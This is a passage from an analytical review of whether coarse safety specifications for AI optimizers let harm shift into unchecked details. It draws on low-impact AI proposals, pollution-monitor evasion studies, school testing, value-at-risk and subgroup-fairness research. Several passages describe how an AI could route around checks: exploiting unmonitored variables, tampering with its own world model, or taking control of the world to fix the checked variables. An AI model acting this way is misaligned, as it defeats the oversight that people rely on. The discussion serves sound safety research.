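*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends such bounds to continuous variables. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves similar bounds for undiscounted totals, provided the totals are finite. The undiscounted bounds are useful for safety because discounting makes harm in the distant future count for almost nothing.

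A coarse check can also limit local harm when the harm changes gradually over distance. Suppose pollution never differs by more than 2 units between points 100 meters apart, and every street is within 200 meters of a monitor. A cap of 15 units at every monitor then keeps every street at or below 19. A cap on the city average would not guarantee this. Even the cap at each monitor could fail if the 2-unit figure comes from measurements of ordinary traffic, because a planner that sent every truck down one narrow street might create a steeper difference than anyone had measured.

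Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, work out what happens when lumping is only approximate. They add up, over all fine states, the gaps between the predicted and the true probabilities, which gives a total error between 0 and 2. After k steps, this error is at most

initial error + k × largest error per step.

If the error per step is 0.001, a hundred steps add at most 0.1, which is often tolerable. The initial error is the bigger worry for hidden harm. A coarse model of this kind assumes a probability distribution over the fine states inside each cell, and the initial error measures how far the real starting distribution is from the assumed one. Suppose a cell contains 100 fine states and the model treats them as equally likely. If an optimizer has picked one of them, the initial error is 0.99 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.98, close to the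 maximum, so the bound is nearly useless.

Michel and Siegle also describe an extreme case in which a model with only one cell has no error per step. All of its error is in the starting point, because the model starts with the system already spread out as it would be in the long run. Approximate lumping is therefore reliable when chance determines the details within a cell, but not when an optimizer chooses them.

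### Harms with a shared cause

Trucks make noise as well as soot. Suppose each kilometer adds 1 unit of soot and 2 units of noise, and the planner would drive 300 kilometers without a limit. A cap of 100 units on soot limits it to 100 kilometers, which cuts noise from 600 units to 200 even though the specification does not cover noise. The visible and hidden harms fall together here because they come from the same activity, whereas the factory in the waste example could replace visible waste with hidden waste.

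This works as long as the ratio of soot to noise stays fixed. Suppose a filter cuts soot to 0.25 units per kilometer and costs less than giving up trips. The planner then fits filters and drives its original 300 kilometers, which produces 75 units of soot and 600 of noise. The cap no longer reduces noise, though noise is no worse than it would be without the cap. If the filters also make the trucks louder, the cap makes noise worse. A modeler who relies on a shared cause therefore has to consider how much it would cost to reduce one harm without the other, which can't be estimated from a strong correlation in past data.

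*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI that changes the world as little as possible, gives a reason to accept loose proxies. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but they would count its disappearance as a major event because it would affect things they do care about. Naiff and Goel require that a large change in the proxy imply a large change in something that matters. A proxy that meets this condition is a good alarm, but a guarantee needs the converse, that a large change in something that matters always shows up in the proxy. The moon doesn't meet that second condition, because most of the terrible things that could happen on Earth would leave it where it is.

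### Checking billions of variables

Billions of proxies together might catch a harm that a single proxy would miss. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed checking so many coarse variables that any large unintended effect would disturb at least one of them, an approach they called "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

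Nobody has to measure these variables precisely. The AI estimates how likely their various values are in a future where it is switched on and in a future where a chance fault kept it off. It then maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is a bounded score for its task, R is the size of the difference between the two futures, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. Choosing μ is itself risky. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lowering it gradually, but they warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

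Using so many variables is attractive partly because a large side effect is less likely to miss all of them. Suppose the side effect has a one in a thousand chance of disturbing any given variable, independently of the others. It then has about a 37 percent chance of disturbing none of 1,000 variables, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disturbing none of 10,000. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise expect each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find an unintended high-impact plan, because the plan must meet all the constraints at once.

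The weak point of this calculation is that it treats the side effect as random, when an optimizer selects plans that leave the checked variables alone. Real variables are also not independent. A plan that leaves one stock exchange undisturbed will probably leave the others undisturbed too.

Armstrong and Levinstein caution that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the check has to catch the AI before it takes control.

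One of their formulas for R also has a technical problem. It takes the largest difference between any cell's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. Billions of variables create so many cells that each may have a tiny probability. Suppose the future is equally likely to land in any of a million cells without the AI, and in any of a million different cells with it. The largest difference is one in a million, so R is almost zero even though the AI has completely changed which cells are possible. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the measure.

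Naiff and Goel criticize the approach on several other grounds:

- **Undoing past effects.** Comparison with a world in which the AI never acted gives it a reason to reverse what it has already done. An AI that had changed the ambulance routes years ago would have a reason to change them back, even if hospitals had since been built around the new ones.
- **Choosing the variables.** A slight change in the Earth's balance could shift the planets' orbits noticeably within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. The variables therefore have to reflect what people care about.
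- **Gaining power.** A more powerful AI can have a larger impact despite the penalty. Naiff and Goel think this is less damaging here than for measures that penalize an AI for making other states of the world harder to reach.
- **Tampering.** An AI that calculates its own impact has an incentive to alter the world model it uses. Guaranteed safe AI is less exposed to this, because a separate verifier does the checking.

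The proposal helps little with the freight planner. Armstrong and Levinstein designed it to stop an AI from remaking the world, and pollution in five neighborhoods would not noticeably affect the rotation of Io. The pollution would show up if the billions of variables included each neighborhood's level, but then 100 variables would have been enough to detect it.

### Limits on pressure and control

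An optimizer might also lack the reason or the ability to seek out hidden harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications that score the state of the world on an unlimited scale, because a system could never finish satisfying them. Armstrong and Levinstein also want the score for the AI's task to be bounded, and a near-perfect score to be fairly easy to get.

The freight planner's operators could follow this advice by asking for any plan that costs at most 110, rather than the cheapest. Plans A and B both qualify, and this request doesn't favor B. Suppose 1,000 plans meet the budget and pass the check, and 20 of them do hidden harm. Picking one at random would do hidden harm 2 percent of the time, while picking the cheapest could do it every time, if the cheapest plan is one of the 20.

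A tighter budget weakens this protection. At a limit of 85, plan B qualifies but plan A no longer does. A company that competes on price has an ongoing reason to lower the budget. The search order also matters, because a program that examines plans from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first one that passes is still minimizing cost.

The planner may also be unable to control which streets get the soot, because it chooses the routes but not the wind. Armstrong and Levinstein make the related argument that if an AI cannot predict a variable precisely, its forecasts of that variable will be similar whether or not the AI is present, which helps distinguish small accidental effects from large deliberate ones.

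But an optimizer can move harm without controlling where it lands. Plan B harms five neighborhoods because a short corridor is cheap, and it might still harm people if the wind determined where its 480 units went. If the wind spread them evenly over 48 neighborhoods, each would get 10 and nobody would be harmed. If it spread them evenly over 20, each would get 24, and the number of harmed neighborhoods would rise from five to 20. Lack of control helps when it dilutes the units below the harmful level or breaks the link between harm and savings.

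Control is also relevant to a dispute about how much a world model must predict. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI, including Dalrymple and colleagues, argue that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification, however complex the world is. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modeling the climate. Critics answer that the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world in general.

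Who is right depends on the specification. A rule that an AI must never send data outside a certain channel may need only a modest model, while a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed one, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because the harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. But a narrow specification is easier to model because it leaves more out.

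Dalrymple and colleagues have a better reply about control. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, an accurate world model should be possible too. By the same reasoning, if an AI can steer a detail, somebody could in principle model it. But this doesn't show that anyone will have modeled the detail before the AI uses it.

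### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept all of the mathematics above and still disagree about a particular system. Their disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. **Does hidden harm pay?** Relocation requires the cheapest harmful plan that passes to cost less than the cheapest harmless one. Shared causes make this less likely, and cheap ways of separating visible from hidden harm make it more likely.
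2. **Can an optimizer target it?** The harm has to land in unchecked details, on purpose or as a by-product, without disturbing any checked variable. This is easier when a few people can bear a large harm that hardly moves the totals for the groups they belong to.
3. **How does it grow as the search gets stronger?** Markov's inequality allows 25 harmed neighborhoods however good the planner is, and plan B harms five. A stronger search might bring the number closer to 25, or it might find a harmless plan that is cheaper still.
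4. **Can people refine the specification in time?** Someone has to notice the harm, find a variable that captures it and add that variable to the model before the damage is serious. The optimizer may meanwhile find another gap.

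## Does hidden harm pay? Evidence from firms, schools and banks held to coarse measures

Factories, schools and banks have worked under coarse limits for decades, and economists have studied how they respond. Their findings bear on whether it is cheaper to leave harm where nobody checks than to get rid of it. To show that harm was relocated, a study must find unchecked harm and also estimate how bad it would have been without the check. Few studies have such an estimate.

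### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits the concentration of small particles in the air. Sampling them takes a lot of manual work, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites sample only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so if pollution does, the schedule is almost certainly the reason.

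Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to test whether pollution rises on days when monitors are off. Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 sites that sampled one day in six held 1.6 percent less particle pollution on sampling days than on the other five, which hardly differed from one another. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual legal standard, and it disappeared when they had been far below it. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near more than 800 sites that sample toxic pollutants on much the same schedule but have no legal standard to meet.

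Zou could also test whether factories were moving work from sampling days to other days, because 490 of the monitoring sites closed. If they had been, the other days should have become cleaner once the sampling stopped. Instead, pollution barely changed on those days and rose on what would have been sampling days. So polluters seem to have cut back briefly and then returned to normal, which did residents a little good. A cut of 1.6 percent on one day in six lowers average pollution by about 0.3 percent. The monitor registers the whole 1.6 percent, so the recorded improvement is about six times the real one.

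The likely reason is that holding back for one day costs much less than holding back all week. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, a dirty industry that often runs below capacity and can presumably pause without losing much. Local governments may also have helped. On sampling days, they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. That comes to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou examined.

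More frequent sampling reduced the problem. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did detect a response at the sites far from any daily monitor. The study's main weakness is its satellite data. The satellite passes at about 10:30 in the morning and averages over squares ten kilometers wide, so it cannot show which factory cut back or what happened at night.

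A local government can also switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors went out of service when local governments were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. This failure differs from plan B, where the average was measured accurately.

### Factories on either side of a river station

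From 2003, China's central government installed several hundred water monitoring stations along its major rivers and, as He, Wang and Zhang explain, used the readings to help decide which local officials to promote. A station measures only pollution that reaches it from upstream, so an official who wants a good reading has little reason to regulate factories just downstream of it.

He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, used a *regression discontinuity* to compare factories just upstream of a water-quality monitoring station with factories just downstream. Close to the station, the two groups should differ only in how strictly officials treat them, so a sudden difference at the station is probably due to that treatment. Total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and other inputs, was more than 24 percent lower among the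 upstream polluters.

That figure is unusually useful because it separately measures what it cost a factory to be on the monitored side of the station, and the cost is large. Most evidence that hiding harm is cheap is circular, because it comes from the fact that people hid it. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, a set of conference slides by the same team (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018), adds an anecdote about how officials apply the pressure. In December 2017, one city government ordered a list of polluting firms to shut down temporarily and tied the end of the shutdown to the readings at three monitoring stations.

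But a gap between neighbors doesn't show that the downstream factories polluted more than they would have without a station, since they may have carried on as before. The evidence for relocation in Chinese rivers comes from Chen, Kahn and colleagues, who studied water targets that were stricter in some places than in others. Polluting activity moved upstream, where it did more damage to everyone living downstream. They also point out that the targets focused on chemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste in the water uses up, so officials had little incentive to spend money on reducing petroleum, lead, mercury or phenol, which do more harm.

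The two problems need different remedies. More stations would reveal a factory that had moved upstream, but they would not detect mercury unless someone tested for it.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper on Chinese air quality, also examines career incentives. The companies that operate a city's monitoring stations can win other contracts from that city. A reform led officials young enough for promotion to give these companies more of this business, but it had no such effect on officials aged 58 and older. Air pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed. As its title indicates, the paper interprets this pattern as capture of the monitors. Officials worked with the same technology and under the same rules, but behaved differently depending on what they stood to gain.

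### Pupils near the pass mark

The US No Child Left Behind Act judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a set score. Suppose a teacher has 30 spare hours, and each hour raises one pupil's score by one point. Ten pupils are 3 points short of passing and one is 30 points short. The teacher can spend the hours on the ten or on the one. Both choices raise the average score equally, but the first adds ten passes and the second adds one.

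Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether schools in Chicago responded to this arithmetic. They compared pupils who took the tests after the law took effect in 2002 with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores but whose results had mattered less. They made the same comparison for a similar district reform in 1996. Both times, reading and math scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, while the weakest pupils did no better than before. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed.

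So schools left the weakest pupils out of an improvement, but there is no clear sign that they made those pupils worse off. The evidence of what teachers did is indirect, because the study used test scores from a single city and had no data on how teachers spent their time. It also doesn't show whether anyone could have helped the weakest pupils with reasonable resources. If an hour of extra teaching does less for a pupil who is far behind, even a school that cared equally about every pupil's score might have spent more time on those in the middle.

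### An investor who may lose money one year in twenty

Banks commonly measure risk by *value-at-risk*, the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $1 million at the 5 percent level, it expects to lose more than $1 million on one day in twenty. A limit on value-at-risk restricts how often big losses happen, but not how big they are.

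*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out what a rational investor does under a value-at-risk limit. Its theorem divides outcomes into three groups. If markets do well, the investor holds roughly what it would have held anyway, less the cost of its insurance. In moderately bad outcomes, its insurance keeps it exactly at the required floor. It leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to the permitted probability. These are always the outcomes in which protection costs the most, whatever the investor's tastes and wealth.

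For example, suppose an investor has $100, and the coming year has a 50 percent chance of being good, a 5 percent chance of each of nine different slumps, and a 5 percent chance of a crash. The market sells claims that pay $1 in one of these eleven outcomes and nothing in the others. A claim on the good year costs 36 cents, a claim on any one slump costs 6 cents, and a claim on the crash costs 10 cents because everyone wants money in a crash. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which equal percentage gains are equally welcome, the investor spends on each outcome in proportion to its probability, putting $50 into the good year and $5 into each of the others.

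Then a regulator rules that the chance of ending below $100 must not exceed 5 percent. The investor can leave only one of its ten bad years uncovered, and it chooses the crash because cover costs 10 cents per dollar there, compared with 6 cents in a slump. Guaranteeing $100 in the nine slumps costs $54. The investor splits the other $46 between the good year and the crash in the same ten-to-one ratio as before.

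| Final wealth in dollars | No limit | Value-at-risk limit | Limit on the cost of insuring remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 139 | 116 | 111 |
| Each slump | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Crash | 50 | 42 | 60 |
| Average shortfall below 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 2 |

The value-at-risk limit leaves the investor worse off in a crash, because the money for insuring against the slumps comes partly out of what the investor would otherwise have kept for one. But it also cuts the average shortfall by more than two thirds, so whether it helps depends on whether the regulator cares more about the average or about banks failing in a crash. The last column shows the alternative Basak and Shapiro recommend, which caps what it would cost to insure against the remaining losses, here at $4. Large losses count for more than small ones under this cap, so the investor keeps more for the crash than it would with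 no limit.

Pollution rules can have the same flaw. Suppose the freight specification allowed at most 5 percent of neighborhoods to reach 20 units. Plan B would meet this limit, and would still meet it if the five neighborhoods received ten times as much pollution.

Researchers dispute how far the theorem applies to real banks. In the model, the regulator looks only at the end of the period, so an investor close to breaching the floor partway through may increase its stake in the hope of recovering. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, object that banks recalculate value-at-risk as they go. When they add this to the model, a trader under the limit always takes less risk than a trader without one, and extreme losses become less likely. They also find that a limit on the average size of the worst losses can always be rewritten as an equivalent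 value-at-risk limit, and vice versa. Frequent checking thus removes much of the need for a better measure.

Other models give mixed results. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that they push the investor toward insuring every outcome, which eases the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg find that the limits tend to calm the market but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. In a model by Bourlès and Deroïan (2025), institutions own shares in one another and each keeps its own probability of default at a target. Closer ties lead them to take more risk, and creditors face larger expected losses. These results are all theoretical. Basak and Shapiro suggest that their result may help explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test it against any bank's records.

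### Caps that leave location free

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from emissions trading. A regulator caps the total pollution from a group of plants and issues permits that add up to the cap. Plants may trade permits, so one that finds it expensive to cut pollution can pay another to cut instead. Much like the freight specification, the cap limits the total but not the location. Critics predicted that pollution would concentrate in poor and minority neighborhoods.

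In 1994, Southern California replaced more than 40 detailed rules for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that help form smog, with a permit market called RECLAIM. The market began with 392 facilities, and the number of permits fell by over 70 percent in ten years. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) matched each facility with three others in California that were in the same industry, had similar past emissions and had stayed under conventional rules. Emissions at the RECLAIM facilities fell by about 20 percent relative to their matches. The size of the fall was not significantly related to the neighborhood's income or ethnic makeup.

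Fowlie and colleagues also checked whether any individual neighborhoods were worse off. Almost every affected neighborhood had less pollution than it would have had under the old rules, and the few exceptions were slightly richer and whiter than average. However, the method assigns a facility's emissions to the area within two miles of it, and wind can carry them farther.

The distribution looks less even once wind is included. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, summarize a 2018 study in which Grainger and Ruangmas repeated the RECLAIM comparison with a model of how pollution spreads. They found larger improvements in richer areas. Black communities gained relative to white ones, and Hispanic communities lost. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, report intermediate results.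 They estimate that trading benefited every demographic group and made the overall distribution more equal, but that white and upper-income residents benefited more. These studies disagree about who gained most, but none finds that the market made the air worse overall.

California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, is a harder test because it caps greenhouse gases but not local pollutants. If the shared-cause argument is right, soot should fall along with carbon, because both come from burning fuel. In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023) studied industrial facilities that only the carbon market regulated. They estimate that the market lowered these facilities' emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides by 3 to 9 percent a year between 2012 and 2017. The gap in pollution exposure between disadvantaged communities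 and others narrowed by 6 to 10 percent a year.

They report that the result appears only when they explicitly model how pollution disperses, so it is no more reliable than that model. The estimates also changed. An early version, which NBER's *California's Carbon Market Cuts Inequality in Air Pollution Exposure* (2020) summarized, covered a slightly different set of pollutants and estimated the narrowing at 21 to 30 percent.

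Campaigners remain unconvinced. Inside Climate News' *Why Do Environmental Justice Advocates Oppose Carbon Markets?* describes reports that support their warnings about communities of color, and points to an oil refinery in Richmond, California, a city where more than 60 percent of residents are people of color. The two sides may partly be answering different questions. The average gap can narrow while people living near one refinery see no improvement, and those residents have good reason to care more about their refinery than the average.

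Deschenes and Weber offer an explanation for why trading didn't concentrate the harm, based on a market that capped summer emissions of nitrogen oxides in 20 eastern states from 2003 to 2008. They estimated what each power plant unit would have emitted without the market. On average the market cut emissions by 28 percent, but the change among coal units ranged from a cut of 1,038 tons a month to an increase of 165. Even so, the health benefits were about as large as if every coal unit had cut by the same percentage, and about as evenly spread across demographic groups. The market cost $413 million per summer, compared with $2.5 billion for the uniform cut.

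This was possible because a plant's cost of cutting pollution had almost nothing to do with how much damage that pollution did. Suppose two plants must cut ten tons between them, and the first can cut more cheaply than the second. Under a uniform rule each plant cuts five tons, while under a market the first plant cuts all ten. If a ton does 3 units of damage near the first plant and 1 near the second, the market prevents 30 units of damage and the uniform rule prevents 20. If the damages are reversed, the market prevents only 10 and the rule still prevents 20. When both situations are equally common, the market prevents 20 on average, the same as the rule.

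Neither sulfur dioxide nor carbon dioxide rose as nitrogen oxides fell, so there is no sign here that plants shifted from a capped pollutant to an uncapped one. A shift between seasons is harder to rule out because the estimates use the uncapped months as part of the comparison. If plants had moved some of their pollution into winter, the summer reduction would look larger than it was. The analysis of who benefited covers only fine particles, but nitrogen oxides also form ozone.

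### Where using the gap was cheaper

| Case | What the check left out | Was using the gap cheaper than reducing the harm? | What happened to the unchecked harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air monitors (Zou) | Five days in six | Yes, when a county was near the limit | Little change |
| Chinese river stations (He and colleagues) | Water just below the station | Yes, by a wide margin | Unknown |
| Chinese river targets (Chen and colleagues) | Places with looser targets | Yes, for polluters able to move | Rose |
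| Chicago pass rates (Neal and Schanzenbach) | Progress far from the pass mark | Probably | No improvement |
| Value-at-risk (Basak and Shapiro) | Size of the worst losses | Yes, in the model | Rose in the model |
| Emissions trading (Fowlie and colleagues, Deschenes and Weber) | Where the pollution falls | No consistent link | Fell in most places |

Organizations exploited gaps in the checks wherever that was clearly cheaper. This supports the pessimists' claim that coarse checks lead organizations to comply only with what is measured, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that checks push harm elsewhere. Of the five real-world cases in the table, only the Chinese river targets show an increase in unchecked harm, and there the polluting activity could move to a place with weaker rules. On American sampling days and in Chicago classrooms, the check produced a smaller benefit than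 the record suggested, but was still better than no check.

Emissions trading differs from the other cases because firms gained nothing from the gap. A permit costs the same wherever the plant is, so a firm saves nothing by polluting a crowded neighborhood rather than an empty one. Neither the firms' decisions nor the permit prices took account of where the damage fell. The optimizer in the freight example doesn't take account of neighborhoods either, but it finds plan B because a short corridor saves fuel. Ignoring location is harmless as long as savings and damage are unrelated. Anyone who writes a coarse specification can check whether they are related beforehand by finding out where the cheap options are and who lives next to them.

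### From organizations to AI planners

An AI planner would probably use gaps more consistently than people do. American counties show almost no six-day cycle when their air is good, perhaps because coordinating a cutback takes effort and officials don't bother unless a penalty is close. A planner that already compares millions of routes needs no extra effort to find the cheap ones, and it would take a one-cent saving whether or not a penalty was close. The small size of Zou's effect is therefore not very reassuring. But a wider search also finds more plans like the night deliveries, which were cheaper and harmed nobody.

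Private motives matter less than they first appear to. Much of the Chinese evidence depends on the desire for promotion, which a freight planner does not have. It therefore has no reason to switch off a monitor or befriend the company that runs the monitor, unless its developers reward it for the readings themselves. But plan B requires no private motive, and private motives can also restrain people. A teacher may stay late with a struggling pupil even though the pass rate will not change, and a plant manager may worry about lawsuits or about meeting the neighbors. The planner has none of these restraints unless someone writes them into its objective.

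I would be least willing to apply the reassuring results from emissions trading to a planner that controls a whole system. In those markets, hundreds of firms made separate decisions about plants that already existed, and the link between cost and damage was weak partly by historical accident. A single planner running all of a city's freight can save money by concentrating traffic, which separate trucking firms would struggle to coordinate. It would determine where the pollution goes as well as how much is emitted, and the short routes might well run through the same few neighborhoods every time.

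Basak and Shapiro's investor is the closest human counterpart to such a planner, because their theorem assumes that the investor optimizes perfectly and pursues only its stated objective. Real traders don't meet that assumption, so the theorem may describe a capable AI system better than it describes a bank. The reply from Cuoco and colleagues also applies to the planner, since a city that checked average pollution hourly as well as daily would stop it from releasing everything while children walk to school.

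## Do limits on large groups protect the smaller groups inside them?

Research on fairness in machine learning offers a closer parallel to an AI planner than firms and schools do. The optimizer is a training program, the limits are explicit mathematical constraints, and researchers can calculate how the result treats any small group they choose. Many of these constraints cover only large groups. For instance, a bank might require its lending model to approve men and women at the same rate.

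*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy example to show how little such a requirement can guarantee. Half of the people are blue and half are green, and each color is half men and half women. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) accepts every blue man and every green woman and rejects everyone else.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
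|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both colors | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Checking color and sex separately gives 50 percent for each color and each sex. Tossing a coin for each person would give the same four results, so this check cannot distinguish the classifier from a coin toss. Kearns and colleagues call this problem *fairness gerrymandering* and stress that it can arise unintentionally.

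The room to shift harm onto smaller groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 intersections, the groups defined by each combination of answers. Fixing the overall acceptance rate and equalizing the rates on each attribute imposes 11 conditions, which leaves 1,013 of the intersections' rates free to vary.

The arithmetic that protected neighborhoods under a pollution cap protects subgroups less here. Suppose a lender approves half of all men. If 80 percent of the men are blue, the lender must approve at least 37.5 percent of the blue men, but if half or fewer are blue, it can reject every blue man. A low cap on a harm protects subgroups better than a requirement of equal rates. If a model wrongly rejects at most 2 percent of men, it wrongly rejects at most 20 percent of any subgroup that makes up a tenth of them.

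Limits on all the smaller groups do protect the larger group that contains them. A large group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts, so equal rates at every intersection guarantee equal rates for each attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out. Researchers still publish checks on single attributes. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports the gap for each attribute separately, but warns that closing all of these gaps does not limit the gap at the intersections.

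### How small a group can be before the limit stops protecting it

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed applying the limit to a huge collection of subgroups at once. For every subgroup g in the collection, they require

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

Here α is the subgroup's share of the population, β is the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and γ is the unfairness the rule permits. The rate can be the acceptance rate or the *false positive rate*, which is the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive. For the false positive rate, α counts only the subgroup's actual negatives.

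Multiplying by α allows smaller groups to differ more from the overall rate. If γ is 0.005, a subgroup with a 10 percent share can differ by 5 percentage points, and one with a 1 percent share by 50. A subgroup with a share below half a percent can differ by any amount.

The same formula can score the freight plans by the share of neighborhoods they harm. Plan B harms 5 percent of neighborhoods overall and 100 percent of the five along its corridor, so those five score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Plan B would therefore exceed a limit of 0.04, but a plan that poisoned a single neighborhood would not, because that neighborhood would score only 0.0099.

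The leniency exists because chance affects observed rates more in small groups. In a subgroup of 20 people with a true acceptance rate of one half, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 11 percentage points. With 2,000 people, it moves the rate by about one point. An auditor who demanded equality in every tiny group would mostly be responding to chance differences. Kearns and colleagues add that no imperfect classifier could satisfy every conceivable group, because one such group consists of the people it misjudged.

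Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that weighting by size allows very high unfairness toward the minorities that need protection. They ask when the large groups' rates are enough to bound the small groups' rates. Their answer requires the attributes to be independent of each other, both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. The ratios then multiply, so if the classifier accepts men 1.2 times as often as women and blue people 1.1 times as often as green people, no combination of gender and color has an acceptance rate more than 1.32 times that of another.

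The toy classifier shows why the second condition matters. Color and sex are unrelated in its population, but among the people it accepts, everyone blue is a man and everyone green is a woman. Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet both conditions by chance, and also prove looser bounds that hold with high probability.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. An auditor cannot just treat each intersection as another large group, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), because the groups multiply exponentially and each one contains too few people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, show which of these two problems is worse. In their bound, the error in measuring unfairness grows roughly with

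√(log(number of groups) / size of the smallest group).

Going from a thousand groups to a million therefore raises the error by about 40 percent, while cutting the smallest group from 10,000 people to 1,000 more than triples it. Kim and colleagues conclude that limited data cannot guarantee fairness for every subgroup. Their training method enforces fairness only for subgroups above a minimum size. It also checks the large groups separately, since many small unchecked groups could together make up most of a large one.

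### Four datasets under two kinds of limit

Fairness gerrymandering might still be rare in practice, because training doesn't reward the toy pattern itself. In their empirical study, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets using two methods. One method equalized false positive rates only across large groups, each defined by a single attribute. The other repeatedly found the worst-treated subgroup and corrected for it. They then searched the resulting classifiers for the subgroup with the highest α × β.

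| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Protected features | Effect on subgroups of limiting only large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime in a community | 18 | Helped, but much less than direct limits |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | Helped nearly as much as direct limits |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3 | Helped, but much less than direct limits |
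| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | No clear relation |

Adult showed a large shortfall despite having even fewer protected features than Law School, so the Law School result doesn't show that large-group limits are enough whenever there are few protected features. On Student, limiting the large groups brought the worst subgroup score down to 0.002 at best and raised the error rate by more than 3 percentage points, while limiting subgroups directly brought the score to zero and raised the error rate by 2 points.

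Direct limits reduced accuracy more on Communities and Crime. They cut the worst subgroup score from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup with a 10 percent share, this means reducing a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5. The error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16, which is a third more mistakes, though Kearns and colleagues regard such increases as mild. Always guessing the more common answer would give an error rate of 0.30.

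As the limits on large groups tightened, the subgroup scores fell on three of the four datasets, as the optimists would expect. The scores should have risen if the limits had pushed unfairness into subgroups. But on two of those three datasets they fell much less than they could have, so a regulator who checked only the large groups would have been too easily satisfied.

The experiments were also small and simple. All of the classifiers were linear, meaning they decided by adding up weighted features, and Kearns and colleagues measured fairness on the same records used for training. A subgroup with a 5 percent share of the Student data contains about 20 students, so a score of zero for that subgroup is weak evidence about the next class. The search for the worst subgroup was approximate and may have missed larger gaps. Kearns and colleagues tested it on Communities and Crime with an exhaustive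 search over 400 subgroups defined by two racial features. After 1,301 rounds of correction, no subgroup in that search scored above 0.0028.

### Calibration inside named groups

A different line of research studies whether a model's probabilities are right for each group. A model is *calibrated* if its predictions match what happens. For example, of all the people to whom it gives a 30 percent chance of default, 30 percent default. Calibration is also a coarse property. If half of those people belong to a group with a 20 percent default rate and the rest to a group with a 40 percent rate, the model is calibrated overall but wrong about both groups. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within each group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

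Some algorithms correct a trained model until it is approximately multicalibrated. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran such algorithms more than 45,000 times to find out when they help. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 named groups. They mainly measured the calibration error in the worst group, on records the models had not seen.

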